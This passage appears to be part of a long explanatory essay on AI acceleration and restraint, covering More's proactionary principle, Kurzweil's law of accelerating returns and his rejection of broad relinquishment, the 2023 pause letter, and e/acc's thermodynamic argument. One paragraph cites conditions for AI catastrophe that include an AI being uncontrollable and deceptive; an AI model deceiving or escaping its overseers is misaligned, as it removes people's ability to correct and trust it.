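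This works when the people running the test survive a bad result. Compensation, his fourth step, also needs somebody alive to receive it. Kelly could answer that he also wants forecasts that imagine "as many horrors as glories", and pilot programmes and testing in particular neighbourhoods or groups, so that a failure shows up while it is still small. For AI, this supports releasing systems in stages, though that helps less with a system that could do its worst damage during the first stage.

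In articles from 2012, the sociologist Steve Fuller described precaution and proaction as the new ideological divide of the century. In 2014 he published *The Proactionary Imperative* with Veronika Lipinska. The title suggests a duty to take risks, whereas More had written mainly about the freedom to take them. According to Holbrook and Briggle, Fuller proposed a welfare state that would reward people for taking risks and protect them from the consequences. He wanted the state in charge because he thought companies would serve profit rather than human potential. Fuller and More agree about risk, but More trusted markets and liability to manage it.

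Fuller also criticised Bostrom's treatment of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he called it "precautionary rather than proactionary" and argued that a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. He may be right about the likelihoods. But a welfare state cannot compensate the dead, and the less likely outcome can still outweigh the more likely one if the loss is large enough and irreversible.

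### Holbrook and Briggle's objection

Fuller describes precautionary policy as preventing the worst outcome and proactionary policy as pursuing the best opportunity. Holbrook and Briggle reply that people disagree about which outcomes are worst and best. When considering fracking, an environmentalist fears pollution and an investor fears poor returns, so either could claim to be cautious. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, was precautionary about fracking and proactionary about solar power. Holbrook and Briggle describe a cynical view that people use either principle only to mask a decision they have already made on other grounds.

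They think the precautionary and proactionary principles can help people discuss their values openly, provided that nobody treats them as decision procedures. In their view, More made the two look like opposites only by caricaturing precaution, and both belong on a continuum of how much knowledge people should gather before acting. They propose replacing the burden of proof with a "burden of risk", under which people should settle who must reduce the uncertainty, who bears which possible harms, and who will mitigate them.

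The moratorium largely bears them out, since the same ten components can approve or reject it. A defender of More can still reply that, even on a continuum, a government must eventually permit or forbid a training run, and that a default settles the matter when the evidence is inconclusive. That is true, but it makes choosing the right default more important, and a default that suits a pesticide may not suit a machine that could end human history. The burden of risk is also more practical than it may look. It would let a government require laboratories to pay for safety research and test their systems before release, even if the government had not proved that the systems were dangerous.

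### More on AI since 2023

In June 2023, three months after the letter, More argued in an essay called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" that regulation which "blocks any innovation until it can be proved safe" prevents trial and error and so reduces learning. He also cited the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that must all hold before an AI catastrophe is a concern, including that the AI has real intelligence, can act in the world, is uncontrollable and is deceptive. If each condition has a probability of one half, multiplying the eight probabilities gives about 0.4 per cent.

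The futurist David Wood objected that there are many separate routes to disaster, so their probabilities roughly add instead of multiplying (Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*). Hackers could take over a system, its designers could overlook a flaw, or several AIs could interact in unexpected ways. Four independent routes with a two per cent chance each give a total chance of nearly eight per cent. Krishnan's conditions also probably aren't independent, since an AI that is intelligent, self-improving and deceptive is presumably harder to control, and this too raises the product of their probabilities.

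In a comment under the post, More conceded that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks, though he still thought his approach mostly right for AI doom specifically. He had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster instead.

Wood's other main criticism concerned the difference between "harm" and "ruin". He agreed that people should let local failures happen and learn from them, but said regulators need a different approach where a failure could be global. More did not answer this directly. He said he was not asking for AI as fast as possible without safety measures, and that his essay listed steps that would slow development compared with doing nothing. He wanted the law to hold creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability rules, product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI, arguing that agencies have bad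 incentives and that industries tend to capture them, and gave the American nuclear power regulator as an example.

His worry about agencies is reasonable, and it has some bearing on a moratorium, which somebody would have to administer. But liability makes people pay only after the event, and after a ruinous one there may be no court, insurer or plaintiff left. Liability could still help indirectly if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent the large one. That depends on whether a catastrophe would resemble the accidents before it, and Wood's distinction matters most if it would not.

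More has kept to the principle since then. In January 2026 he debated Yudkowsky online, together with Vita-More and Anders Sandberg. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, presented More as advocating the proactionary principle and Yudkowsky as advocating a global halt. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer identifies as a transhumanist, reports that More stressed the danger of *not* using artificial general intelligence, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and the technology could help. This argument applies his earlier component about lost opportunities to the whole living population.

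More's own technical forecast makes the benefits lost to a near-term pause look smaller. In a conversation with Giulio Prisco, he doubted that today's language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and said that people often take up new technology slowly because of regulation and culture (Prisco, in *A conversation with Max More*). If he is right, pausing the training of such models would delay few cures but also prevent little danger. The case for a pause then depends on whether his forecast lowers the models' expected benefits more than their expected dangers.

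## What is the law of accelerating returns, and why did Kurzweil reject broad relinquishment?

Unlike More, who expected AI to change the world slowly because firms and governments take a long time to adapt, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected progress to keep getting faster, because each generation of tools helps people make the next one. He called this the law of accelerating returns. Vinge had argued that the singularity was certain because competition would defeat any ban, but Kurzweil inferred it from the historical record of technology. His essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (Kurzweil, 2001) describes "the inevitable emergence" of computers that far exceed the human brain, and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) calls the singularity "the inexorable result" of the law.

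### The law and its S-curves

The law of accelerating returns describes evolution, in which Kurzweil includes technology. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create its next stage, so Kurzweil thinks its speed and power grow exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth rises too. Good's intelligence explosion begins when a machine can design better machines, but Kurzweil thinks the acceleration began with the first cells and that self-designing machines will be only its next stage. In a restatement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he expected the acceleration to continue "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression".

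His broadest evidence is the shrinking time between major events. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took a few. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (Steady doubling would give about 14,800, but he thought the doubling time was also shrinking.)

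There is no standard unit for a "year of progress", however, so any estimate depends on which events are counted. Kurzweil plotted the key events chosen by fifteen thinkers and reference works, and admitted that their criteria varied. People also remember recent history in more detail than ancient history, so the events on any such list would cluster towards the present even if progress had not sped up.

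His evidence on computing is much better. Any single method of improving computers follows an S-curve, with progress that is slow, then rapid, then levels off as the method approaches its limit. In *celebrating*, a collection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of the 2005 book, Kurzweil gives the example of the vacuum tube. Engineers shrank tubes through the 1950s until they could not make them smaller and maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which already had a niche in portable radios, then replaced them. Integrated circuits, which Moore's law describes, were by his count the fifth such method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, tubes and transistors. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

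A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new method is ready in time and has a higher ceiling than the last. Suppose each method improves computers a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls. If its successor starts immediately, performance doubles about every two years in the long run. If the successor takes another ten years to arrive, performance doubles only about every three years. Kurzweil expects successors to arrive on time because research money moves to the next method as the old one matures. That is plausible, and it happened four times in computing, but it requires someone to fund the next method before anyone needs it.

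Kurzweil's law describes the growth of "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. In biology the purpose is survival, and for technology he suggests economic success as the measure. So the law could hold for a technology that sold very well and did great harm. His belief that the result will be good rests instead on his view that evolution is the purpose of life and the singularity is "the goal of our civilization", though he insists that destiny is not the basis of his predictions.

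### The model

Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* is what the world knows about building computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers are better tools for designing computers:

*V = aW*

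*growth of W per year = bV*

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that *W* grows by *abW* a year. Because this growth is proportional to *W*, *W* grows exponentially, and so does *V*, with a constant doubling time.

But the doubling time had changed. When Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He therefore added *N*, total spending on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now grows by *bNV* a year, and the growth rate of *V* becomes *abN*. If the growth rate starts at *k*, and spending grows at a rate *g*, the solution is

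*V = V₀ × exp[(k/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]*

This is a double exponential, meaning that its exponent also grows exponentially. The formula printed in the essay instead raises a constant to a multiple of *t* and then raises the result to another multiple of *t*. That is equivalent to raising a constant to a multiple of *t²*, so the growth rate would rise only linearly. Kurzweil's equations imply faster growth than his printed formula does, so the error understates his case.

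Suppose that computing power per dollar initially doubles every three years. The table gives the factor by which it then grows under three assumptions about spending.

| Years | Spending stays level | Spending doubles every ten years | Spending doubles every ten years until year 20, then stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 28 | 28 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 790 | 790 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 620,000 | 10,000 |
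| All thirty | 1,000 | 14 billion | 230 million |

In Kurzweil's model, holding spending flat for the last ten years leaves computers with one-sixtieth of the computing power per dollar they would otherwise have. If spending fell to zero, the growth rate *abN* would also be zero. So even in this model, the trend depends on continued investment.

He also fitted a curve to the 49 machines. Tidied up, the fit gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys as ten to the power of

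*6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11*

For 1900 the exponent is −5, or one calculation in a little over a day. For 2000 it is 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The curve reaches that figure in late 2023 and ten billion times that figure in 2049, matching the dates he gives. The curve is so steep that large errors in the estimate change the dates little. Kurzweil wrote that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, the date would slip by only about nine years.

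The fitted curve is hard to reconcile with the model, though. Its growth rate in 2000 is 3.4 times its rate in 1900. If the growth rate were proportional to spending, as the model assumes, spending on computing would have risen only 3.4-fold in a century. It rose far more than that, and Kurzweil himself says that investment in new high-technology companies grew more than a thousandfold in 25 years. Each extra dollar must therefore have sped up growth much less than he assumed.

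If growth responds only weakly to money, the table exaggerates how much level spending would slow it, and a government would find it hard to hold back the trend by trimming budgets. But that weak response would also undermine the forecast of ever faster growth. The AI researcher Chollet goes further in *The Singularity is not coming*, arguing that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. That can't be true of computing power per dollar, but it could be true of science as a whole if discoveries get harder about as fast as the resources for making them grow.

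### What a smooth curve shows

Kurzweil's curve for computing runs through two world wars and the Great Depression without an obvious break. He wrote that every point on such a graph represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and found it remarkable that such chaotic events should produce such predictable trends. He has compared this to a gas, whose particles move unpredictably while the gas as a whole obeys simple laws. He concluded that if no particular war, bankruptcy or invention made a difference, particular choices do not matter much. In a 2001 essay, he asked whether war or ethical debate might thwart the trend, and said he strongly believed they would not. He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around.

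The comparison with a gas supports only part of this argument. No single molecule affects the temperature of a gas, but a person can change it by cooling the container. The smooth curve is good evidence that one company cannot stop progress in computing by dropping out. Kurzweil gave the example of Sun Microsystems, the computer maker that Bill Joy helped found, and thought it would go out of business if it stopped making more powerful computers. But the curve is not evidence of what would happen if most of the people paying for the research stopped together, because that never happened in the period it covers.

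Another reason wars are a poor test is that governments at war wanted computers and spent heavily on them. The first programmable computers came out of the Second World War, and Kurzweil's 49 machines include one that British codebreakers used. We can't infer from wartime progress how computing would fare under a treaty in which governments agreed not to spend heavily on it.

The graph's scale also hides long pauses in progress. The fitted curve climbs by more than fourteen powers of ten in a century. If everyone had stopped improving computers for five years around 1950, the curve would have fallen behind by a factor of nearly five, but that drop would be only about a twentieth of the graph's height. A reader could easily miss it among the scattered points for individual machines. Five years is also ten times as long as the pause that the 2023 open letter requested.

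In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that the investment will continue because the main force driving technology is an "economic imperative". He had seen this at his own speech-recognition company, where each slightly more intelligent version increased sales. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not even give away the one before that. Three competitors survived, all with very similar software, and firms that fell behind went out of business. To stop this, he wrote, we would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition".

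So the claim that nobody can stop progress depends on a theory of incentives, close to Vinge's argument from competition, and the exponential curves add little to it. The speech-recognition story shows that a firm has to keep going while its rivals are free to carry on, but not what the three firms would have done under a rule that bound all of them. Kurzweil also did not always treat policy as powerless. In the same essay he complained that the high interest rates of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, were destroying trillions of dollars of wealth, though he said on the same page that the bank had little real power.

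### The dates and their critics

Kurzweil has kept the same two dates for a long time. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter about him, reports his forecasts that AI will match people at every kind of task by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, which is what he means by the singularity. *The Singularity is Nearer*, the sequel to his 2005 book, still puts the singularity at around 2045. He thinks people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt to it. His forecast is much gentler than Vinge's because sixteen years separate human-level AI from the singularity, and the resulting superior intelligence is partly human.

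Some objections to the singularity don't apply to Kurzweil's version of it. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says that there is no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to improve infinitely fast at some date, because the doubling time would have to shrink to zero. Kurzweil agrees. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend the change, and in his model the doubling time keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

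A more serious objection is that his whole series of S-curves may be part of one larger S-curve. Early on, an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. When it has reached a tenth of its final height, it is only ten per cent below the exponential it resembled at the start, a gap too small to see on a graph covering fourteen powers of ten. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, compares exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles impressively for a short time. He accepts that Moore's law held for decades, but thinks the doubling is physically impossible to sustain indefinitely. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a limit, but in his models growth does not approach it in this century. They disagree about where the limit is, which cannot be determined from the curve alone.

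Paul Allen, the cofounder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the date of 2045 in a 2011 article. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of scientific progress, and Allen saw no sign of one.

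Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Even there, Kurzweil had called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient". On software, he had argued for a decade that the brain's design cannot be too complicated to copy, because the human genome holds only about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive. He estimated that it would compress to 23 million, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word.

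The argument is clever, but a short set of instructions may still be very hard to understand. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and much of what an adult brain can do comes from years of experience. Allen seems to have been right that neuroscience would not produce the software soon. But the language models of the 2020s came mostly from his third route, building something from scratch, so slow progress in neuroscience is now weak evidence about when a singularity might occur.

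Kurzweil's economic forecasts have done badly. In January 2001 he wrote that the boom of the 1990s "was not a bubble", that stock prices should triple, that recessions would probably be shallow and short, and that the growth rate of the economy would keep doubling about every decade. At that rate, growth of 3.5 per cent a year would have reached 14 per cent by 2021. American growth averaged about two per cent over those twenty years, with a very severe recession in 2008. Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality, but he estimated the effect at one percentage point a year or a little more.

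The economic forecast probably failed because people need more than computing power. Princeton CITP points out that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has not made anybody ten billion times happier. Each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but the gains in health grow more like a savings account than like Moore's law. Computers may therefore improve exactly as Kurzweil predicts while the benefits meant to justify haste arrive much more slowly.

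### Joy's proposal

Kurzweil's forecast alarmed Joy, who believed it. The two met by chance in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after both had spoken at a technology conference, and Joy dated his unease about the new century to that day. In his April 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He was worried about self-replication, because a bomb explodes only once, but an engineered germ or a molecular machine that copies itself can spread from a single mistake. He thought that small groups might be able to build such things without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons need.

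Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This goes much further than a pause because it has no end date and covers whole lines of research.

Kurzweil took the danger seriously. He expected that a routine college laboratory would soon be able to create pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. When he and Joy appeared together as optimist and pessimist, he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangers were feasible. On one panel, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but that because progress was accelerating, the same amount would take only 25 years. On this point the law of accelerating returns supports Joy, because it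 implies that the dangers will arrive sooner along with the cures.

### Kurzweil's reasons against broad relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise + Peril*, his October reply to Joy, that these developments were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and oversight. He gave several reasons over the next few years, most of which do not depend on the law of accelerating returns.

Kurzweil's first reason for rejecting broad relinquishment is that people would lose the benefits of the technology. He asks whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same technology. This argument assumes only that medical research sometimes works. The law of accelerating returns affects how large the loss would be. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a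 year to life expectancy every year, in which case almost any delay would be terrible. Life expectancy has risen much more slowly than that.

He also thinks the benefits and dangers come from the same research, so we cannot keep one and drop the other. He quotes Ted Kaczynski, the anti-technology terrorist, on how medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and names him only after the quotation. Kurzweil agrees with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers are inseparable, but disagrees about whether the benefits are worth the risks. This link is a strong reason not to give up biotechnology as a whole, but a weaker reason not to give up a particular product of it, a distinction Kurzweil goes on to draw himself.

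Kurzweil also argued that a ban would drive research underground, where the "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have all the expertise. This argument doesn't depend on the law of accelerating returns either, and it partly conflicts with his model, in which growth is proportional to spending. If a ban left only a hundredth of the money and computers in place, a technology that had doubled in power every three years would take 300 years to double. Kurzweil says that underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics and regulation", but it would not have thousands of companies behind it. Underground work on engineered germs, which may need little money, is more worrying than underground work on AI systems that need a great deal of computing power. Outlaws could also borrow tools from research that remained legal.

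A ban might also need intolerable enforcement. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on all these fronts, and that even this would probably fail because the remaining underground work would favour destructive uses. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, his earlier reply to Joy, More made a similar argument. He asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies when nobody had stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia". How intrusive a ban would have to be depends on what it covers. Watching a few very large projects would take far less policing than watching every biology laboratory in the world.

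His remaining reasons do rely on a trend, or on the theory of incentives behind it. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called relinquishing technological advancement "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". That is true of a country that gives up a valuable technology while others keep it, but much less clearly true if all countries give it up. He also called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable end result" of a trend towards miniaturisation across all technology, pursued by a myriad of separate projects. This is the only one of his reasons that needs something like the law, and it has the same weakness as the smooth curves. Having many independent projects makes a field hard to stop by accident or by persuading a few people, but not impossible to stop on purpose.

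### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil rejected broad relinquishment but supported a narrower form. He wrote that he and Joy both believed that technology "will and should progress", and that they differed over the "granularity" of what people should give up. He considered renouncing all technology neither desirable nor feasible, and giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology equally untenable. But he thought responsible technologists should give up particular things within a field, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment.

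Kurzweil gives two examples of narrower relinquishment. The first is a proposal from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that nanotechnologists agree not to develop physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. The second is a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own replication codes. In what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "Broadcast Architecture", each device would instead have to obtain its codes from a secure central server, which could refuse to send them, so a device that escaped could still do harm but could not multiply.

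Kurzweil says that self-replication is the cheapest way to make the billions of tiny machines that nanotechnology would require. By his own theory, a ban on all replication would fail because it would conflict with the economic imperative. Merkle's design keeps cheap replication and prevents only unauthorized replication, so a firm that adopts it loses little. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore has the best chance where the safe version of a product is nearly as profitable as the dangerous one. It is much harder to say whether advanced AI has such a safe version, and the nanotechnology examples don't settle that.

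A terrorist would ignore this guideline, just as he would ignore Joy's broad ban. Kurzweil therefore added regulators, defensive technologies comparable to an immune system, and computer-assisted police surveillance. He admitted that balancing such surveillance against privacy would be one of the great challenges of the century. So he too relies on enforcement, and he and Joy disagree here about how much of it people can accept.

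Kurzweil's evidence that defences can work is the response to computer viruses. People first feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but protective software has kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefit that people get from computers. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people. He replied that this strengthens the comparison, because more people are willing to release a virus that doesn't kill and society makes less effort to stop it. He may be right about effort. But people learned to defend computers by suffering thousands of attacks and repairing the damage afterwards, which would not be possible with a pathogen that killed hundreds of millions of people on its first release.

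Fine-grained relinquishment also limits what Kurzweil can mean by "inevitable". If professional rules can decide whether nanotechnology includes free-living replicators, then people's choices affect the form the technology takes, even if they can't prevent it from arriving. The Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes his call to plan early so that people can enjoy the benefits of these technologies while keeping the dangers under control. In the terms of the first section, he thought restraint over whole fields was hopeless and recommended steering.

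### The pause letter of 2023

Kurzweil did not sign the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. *Statement from Ray Kurzweil* (Kurzweil, 2023), issued on 9 May, gave three reasons. The criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. Those who agreed to a pause might "fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree". AI also promised great benefits in medicine, education, renewable energy and many other fields. He thought a more tailored approach could address the signers' concerns without compromising research in these fields.

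The argument is very close to the one he had used against Joy, but the letter proposed much less than Joy had. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the letter, explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (31 March 2023) that the letter did not imply a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. A six-month limit on one kind of training run looks more like fine-grained relinquishment than like giving up a field, so the loss of benefits is the weakest of his three reasons here.

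He has a better case on vagueness. The FAQ says the limit covers models "larger than GPT-4", whereas the letter says "more powerful". An inspector could measure size, for example by the computation used in training, but a smaller model with better methods may be more powerful than a larger one. To enforce the pause, a government would have had to choose one of these definitions.

The statement does not mention the law of accelerating returns, although the law would have strengthened Kurzweil's point about falling behind. If a technology doubles in power every year, a rival who ignores a six-month pause makes it about 1.4 times as powerful in that time. If it doubles every three months, the rival makes it four times as powerful. The faster Kurzweil thinks progress is, the more a one-sided pause should worry him, and the more it would matter to get rivals to agree to the pause.

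Kurzweil offered few details of what a tailored approach would involve. He mentioned that he had taken part in the 2017 Asilomar conference and helped create its guidelines for developing AI ethically. Those guidelines are voluntary, so the coordination problem he raised against the pause applies to them too, since a laboratory that follows them can fall behind one that doesn't.

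## Who argues for acceleration today, and do they rely on inevitability?

By the time Kurzweil commented on the pause letter, a small group of mostly pseudonymous Twitter users had spent a year arguing for speed much more bluntly than he did. They called their view effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as Beff Jezos. Santiago Cortés reported in *E/acc rising* that Forbes had identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had founded an AI hardware company.

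Verdon described the beginnings of e/acc in a conversation transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He had worked in physics and leaned toward transhumanism. In Twitter's live audio rooms he met bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, and the group bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and people who "seek to control our lives". The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon for his podcast, says Verdon meant e/acc as a cultural counterforce to people who want less growth or expect AI to end in disaster.

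A supporter writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that the movement is mostly about AI for now but really about everything people used to discuss on the Extropian mailing lists. Both groups distrust central control, but the Extropians started from what an individual might want, such as a longer life, whereas Verdon and his friends started from claims about where the universe is heading.

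### A force that "cannot be stopped"

A user called swarthy published the first e/acc manifesto on 31 May 2022, and Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces its ten points. The second says that technology and market forces, or "technocapital", are accelerating, and the third says "This force cannot be stopped." But the ninth says, in capital letters, that humans have agency right now and can affect the advent of the inflection, and the tenth defines e/acc as an attempt to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity".

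These points are hard to reconcile, since nobody can raise the probability of something that is already certain. Perhaps swarthy meant that technocapital will keep growing whatever people do, but that a singularity may not follow because humanity might destroy itself first. The sixth point, that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe, fits this reading. Swarthy's view would then be similar to that of the young Yudkowsky, who thought the singularity was certain unless humanity died out first.

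On this reading, the advice to hurry depends on whether speed makes extinction less likely. Swarthy says only that trying to stall progress "isn't risk free", but hurrying isn't either. According to the manifesto, whoever first controls the "hyper-parameters" of AI and technocapital will also have immense agency over the future of consciousness. If so, it matters a great deal who those people are and what they choose. That is at least as much a reason to steer progress as to speed it up.

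### The thermodynamic argument

Six weeks later Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive similar advice from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Life emerged through "dissipative adaptation", a process described by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings and so preserve and copy itself.
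2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to more entropy, mostly by turning it into heat.
3. Living things replicate because more of them use up free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of this principle.
4. Intelligence speeds the process up, because an intelligent creature can spot patterns that help it to get resources.
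5. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that gives the resources to the most useful of them.
6. People should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. Its limit is the technocapital singularity.

Physicists can check only step 2. Steps 4 and 5 apply a principle about matter to minds and markets by analogy. Step 6 is a recommendation, but none of the earlier steps includes the claim that the process is good.

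### What the physics shows

England's work builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks proved for a system in contact with a large body at a steady temperature:

*probability of a path ÷ probability of the same path in reverse = exp(heat released ÷ kT)*

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *kT* is a natural unit for the energy of heat. A process that releases ten of these units is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse, which explains why some changes are hard to undo. But the relation only compares a process with its own reversal, so it is not enough by itself to determine which of two different futures is more likely.

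England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used the relation to find the least heat that something must give off when it copies itself. If *g* is the rate at which each copy makes another, and *δ* is the rate at which a copy turns back into the materials it came from, then

*entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)*

A replicator that copies itself a million times as fast as its copies revert must therefore produce at least 13.8 units of entropy per copy. The formula also sets a maximum growth rate, which is higher for replicators that give off more heat, but it does not imply that replicators tend toward that maximum.

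Physicists disagree about how much even this establishes. David Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's starting relation by a different route and judged that the analysis rests on credible physical principles. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general method but rejects the usual interpretation of the result. He extended the bound to a population of *n* replicators:

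*entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n*

The left side is a fixed number that depends on the replicator's chemistry, but the right side grows without limit as the population does. So no replicator can both multiply and revert at constant rates per individual. Replicators usually break down into other waste products instead (a dead bacterium, for example, does not turn back into the sugar it ate). Kolchinsky concludes that in that case copying and decay are independent processes, and no universal law connects their speeds to the heat given off. If he is right, the bound cannot support step 3.

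The physics behind step 2 is in a later paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, did compare two different outcomes, for a collection of particles that an outside force drives while a heat bath surrounds it. Call the outcomes A and B. Their result has four terms, each a difference between A and B:

*ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = room + reversibility + heat − fluctuations*

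"Room" measures how many arrangements of the particles count as that outcome. "Reversibility" is larger when the system could easily go back, usually because no high energy barrier blocks the return. "Heat" is the average amount released on the way to the outcome, and "fluctuations" corrects for how much that amount varies.

Jezos and bayeslord's step 2 uses only the heat term. If A releases ten units more heat than B and they are otherwise equal, A is 22,000 times as likely. But if only one arrangement counts as A for every 22,000 that count as B, the advantage disappears, and highly organised states tend to have few arrangements. Perunov and his colleagues claim a general tendency only for cases where the number of arrangements and reversibility are equal. Their heat term also concerns how a state forms. It does not imply that the state will go on to use more energy than its rivals, which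 is what the accelerationists need to show.

Other researchers are divided. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) gives a reading close to step 2, in which systems tend to follow paths that dissipate more, even without natural selection. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because the link between the equation and actual physical systems is unclear, and quotes a description of a system that ended up less able to absorb work than before. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) argues that the quality of a life-supporting process cannot depend on the amount of dissipation alone, and that real systems seem to tend toward intermediate values.

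England's work may help to explain how some organised matter arose, but it doesn't show that the universe favours bigger economies or smarter machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading* summarises e/acc as the view that superhuman AI is a "thermodynamic inevitability". That claim is stronger than anything in the *Notes*, which describe a "bias" and outcomes that are "statistically favored", and much stronger than the physics supports.

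### From a tendency to a duty

Even if step 2 were true, it would not single out the futures that Jezos and bayeslord want. A large nuclear war would also turn a great deal of free energy into heat, and very quickly. They could reply that a civilisation spreading through space would eventually use up far more, which is probably right. But they would then need a reason to prefer the long run, and the claim that some futures are likelier is not such a reason.

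A reader made the moral objection in a comment under the post, describing a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but refuses because it is the "will of the universe" that the nitrogen and carbon in her body should feed younger living things. The doctor's account of the nitrogen cycle might be accurate, but nobody would think it a reason to withhold treatment. Some supporters of e/acc answer this kind of objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This changes the subject from whether the outcome is good to whether anyone can avoid it.

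The argument also does not favour people over whatever might replace them. Jezos and bayeslord accept this, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that some of its members, Jezos included, consider themselves post-humanists. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They also say that nobody need worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no argument for this, and they need one, because on their own view a future without consciousness would have lost what they set out to preserve. Evolution favours whatever reproduces successfully, so they would have to show that a machine needs to be conscious to do that.

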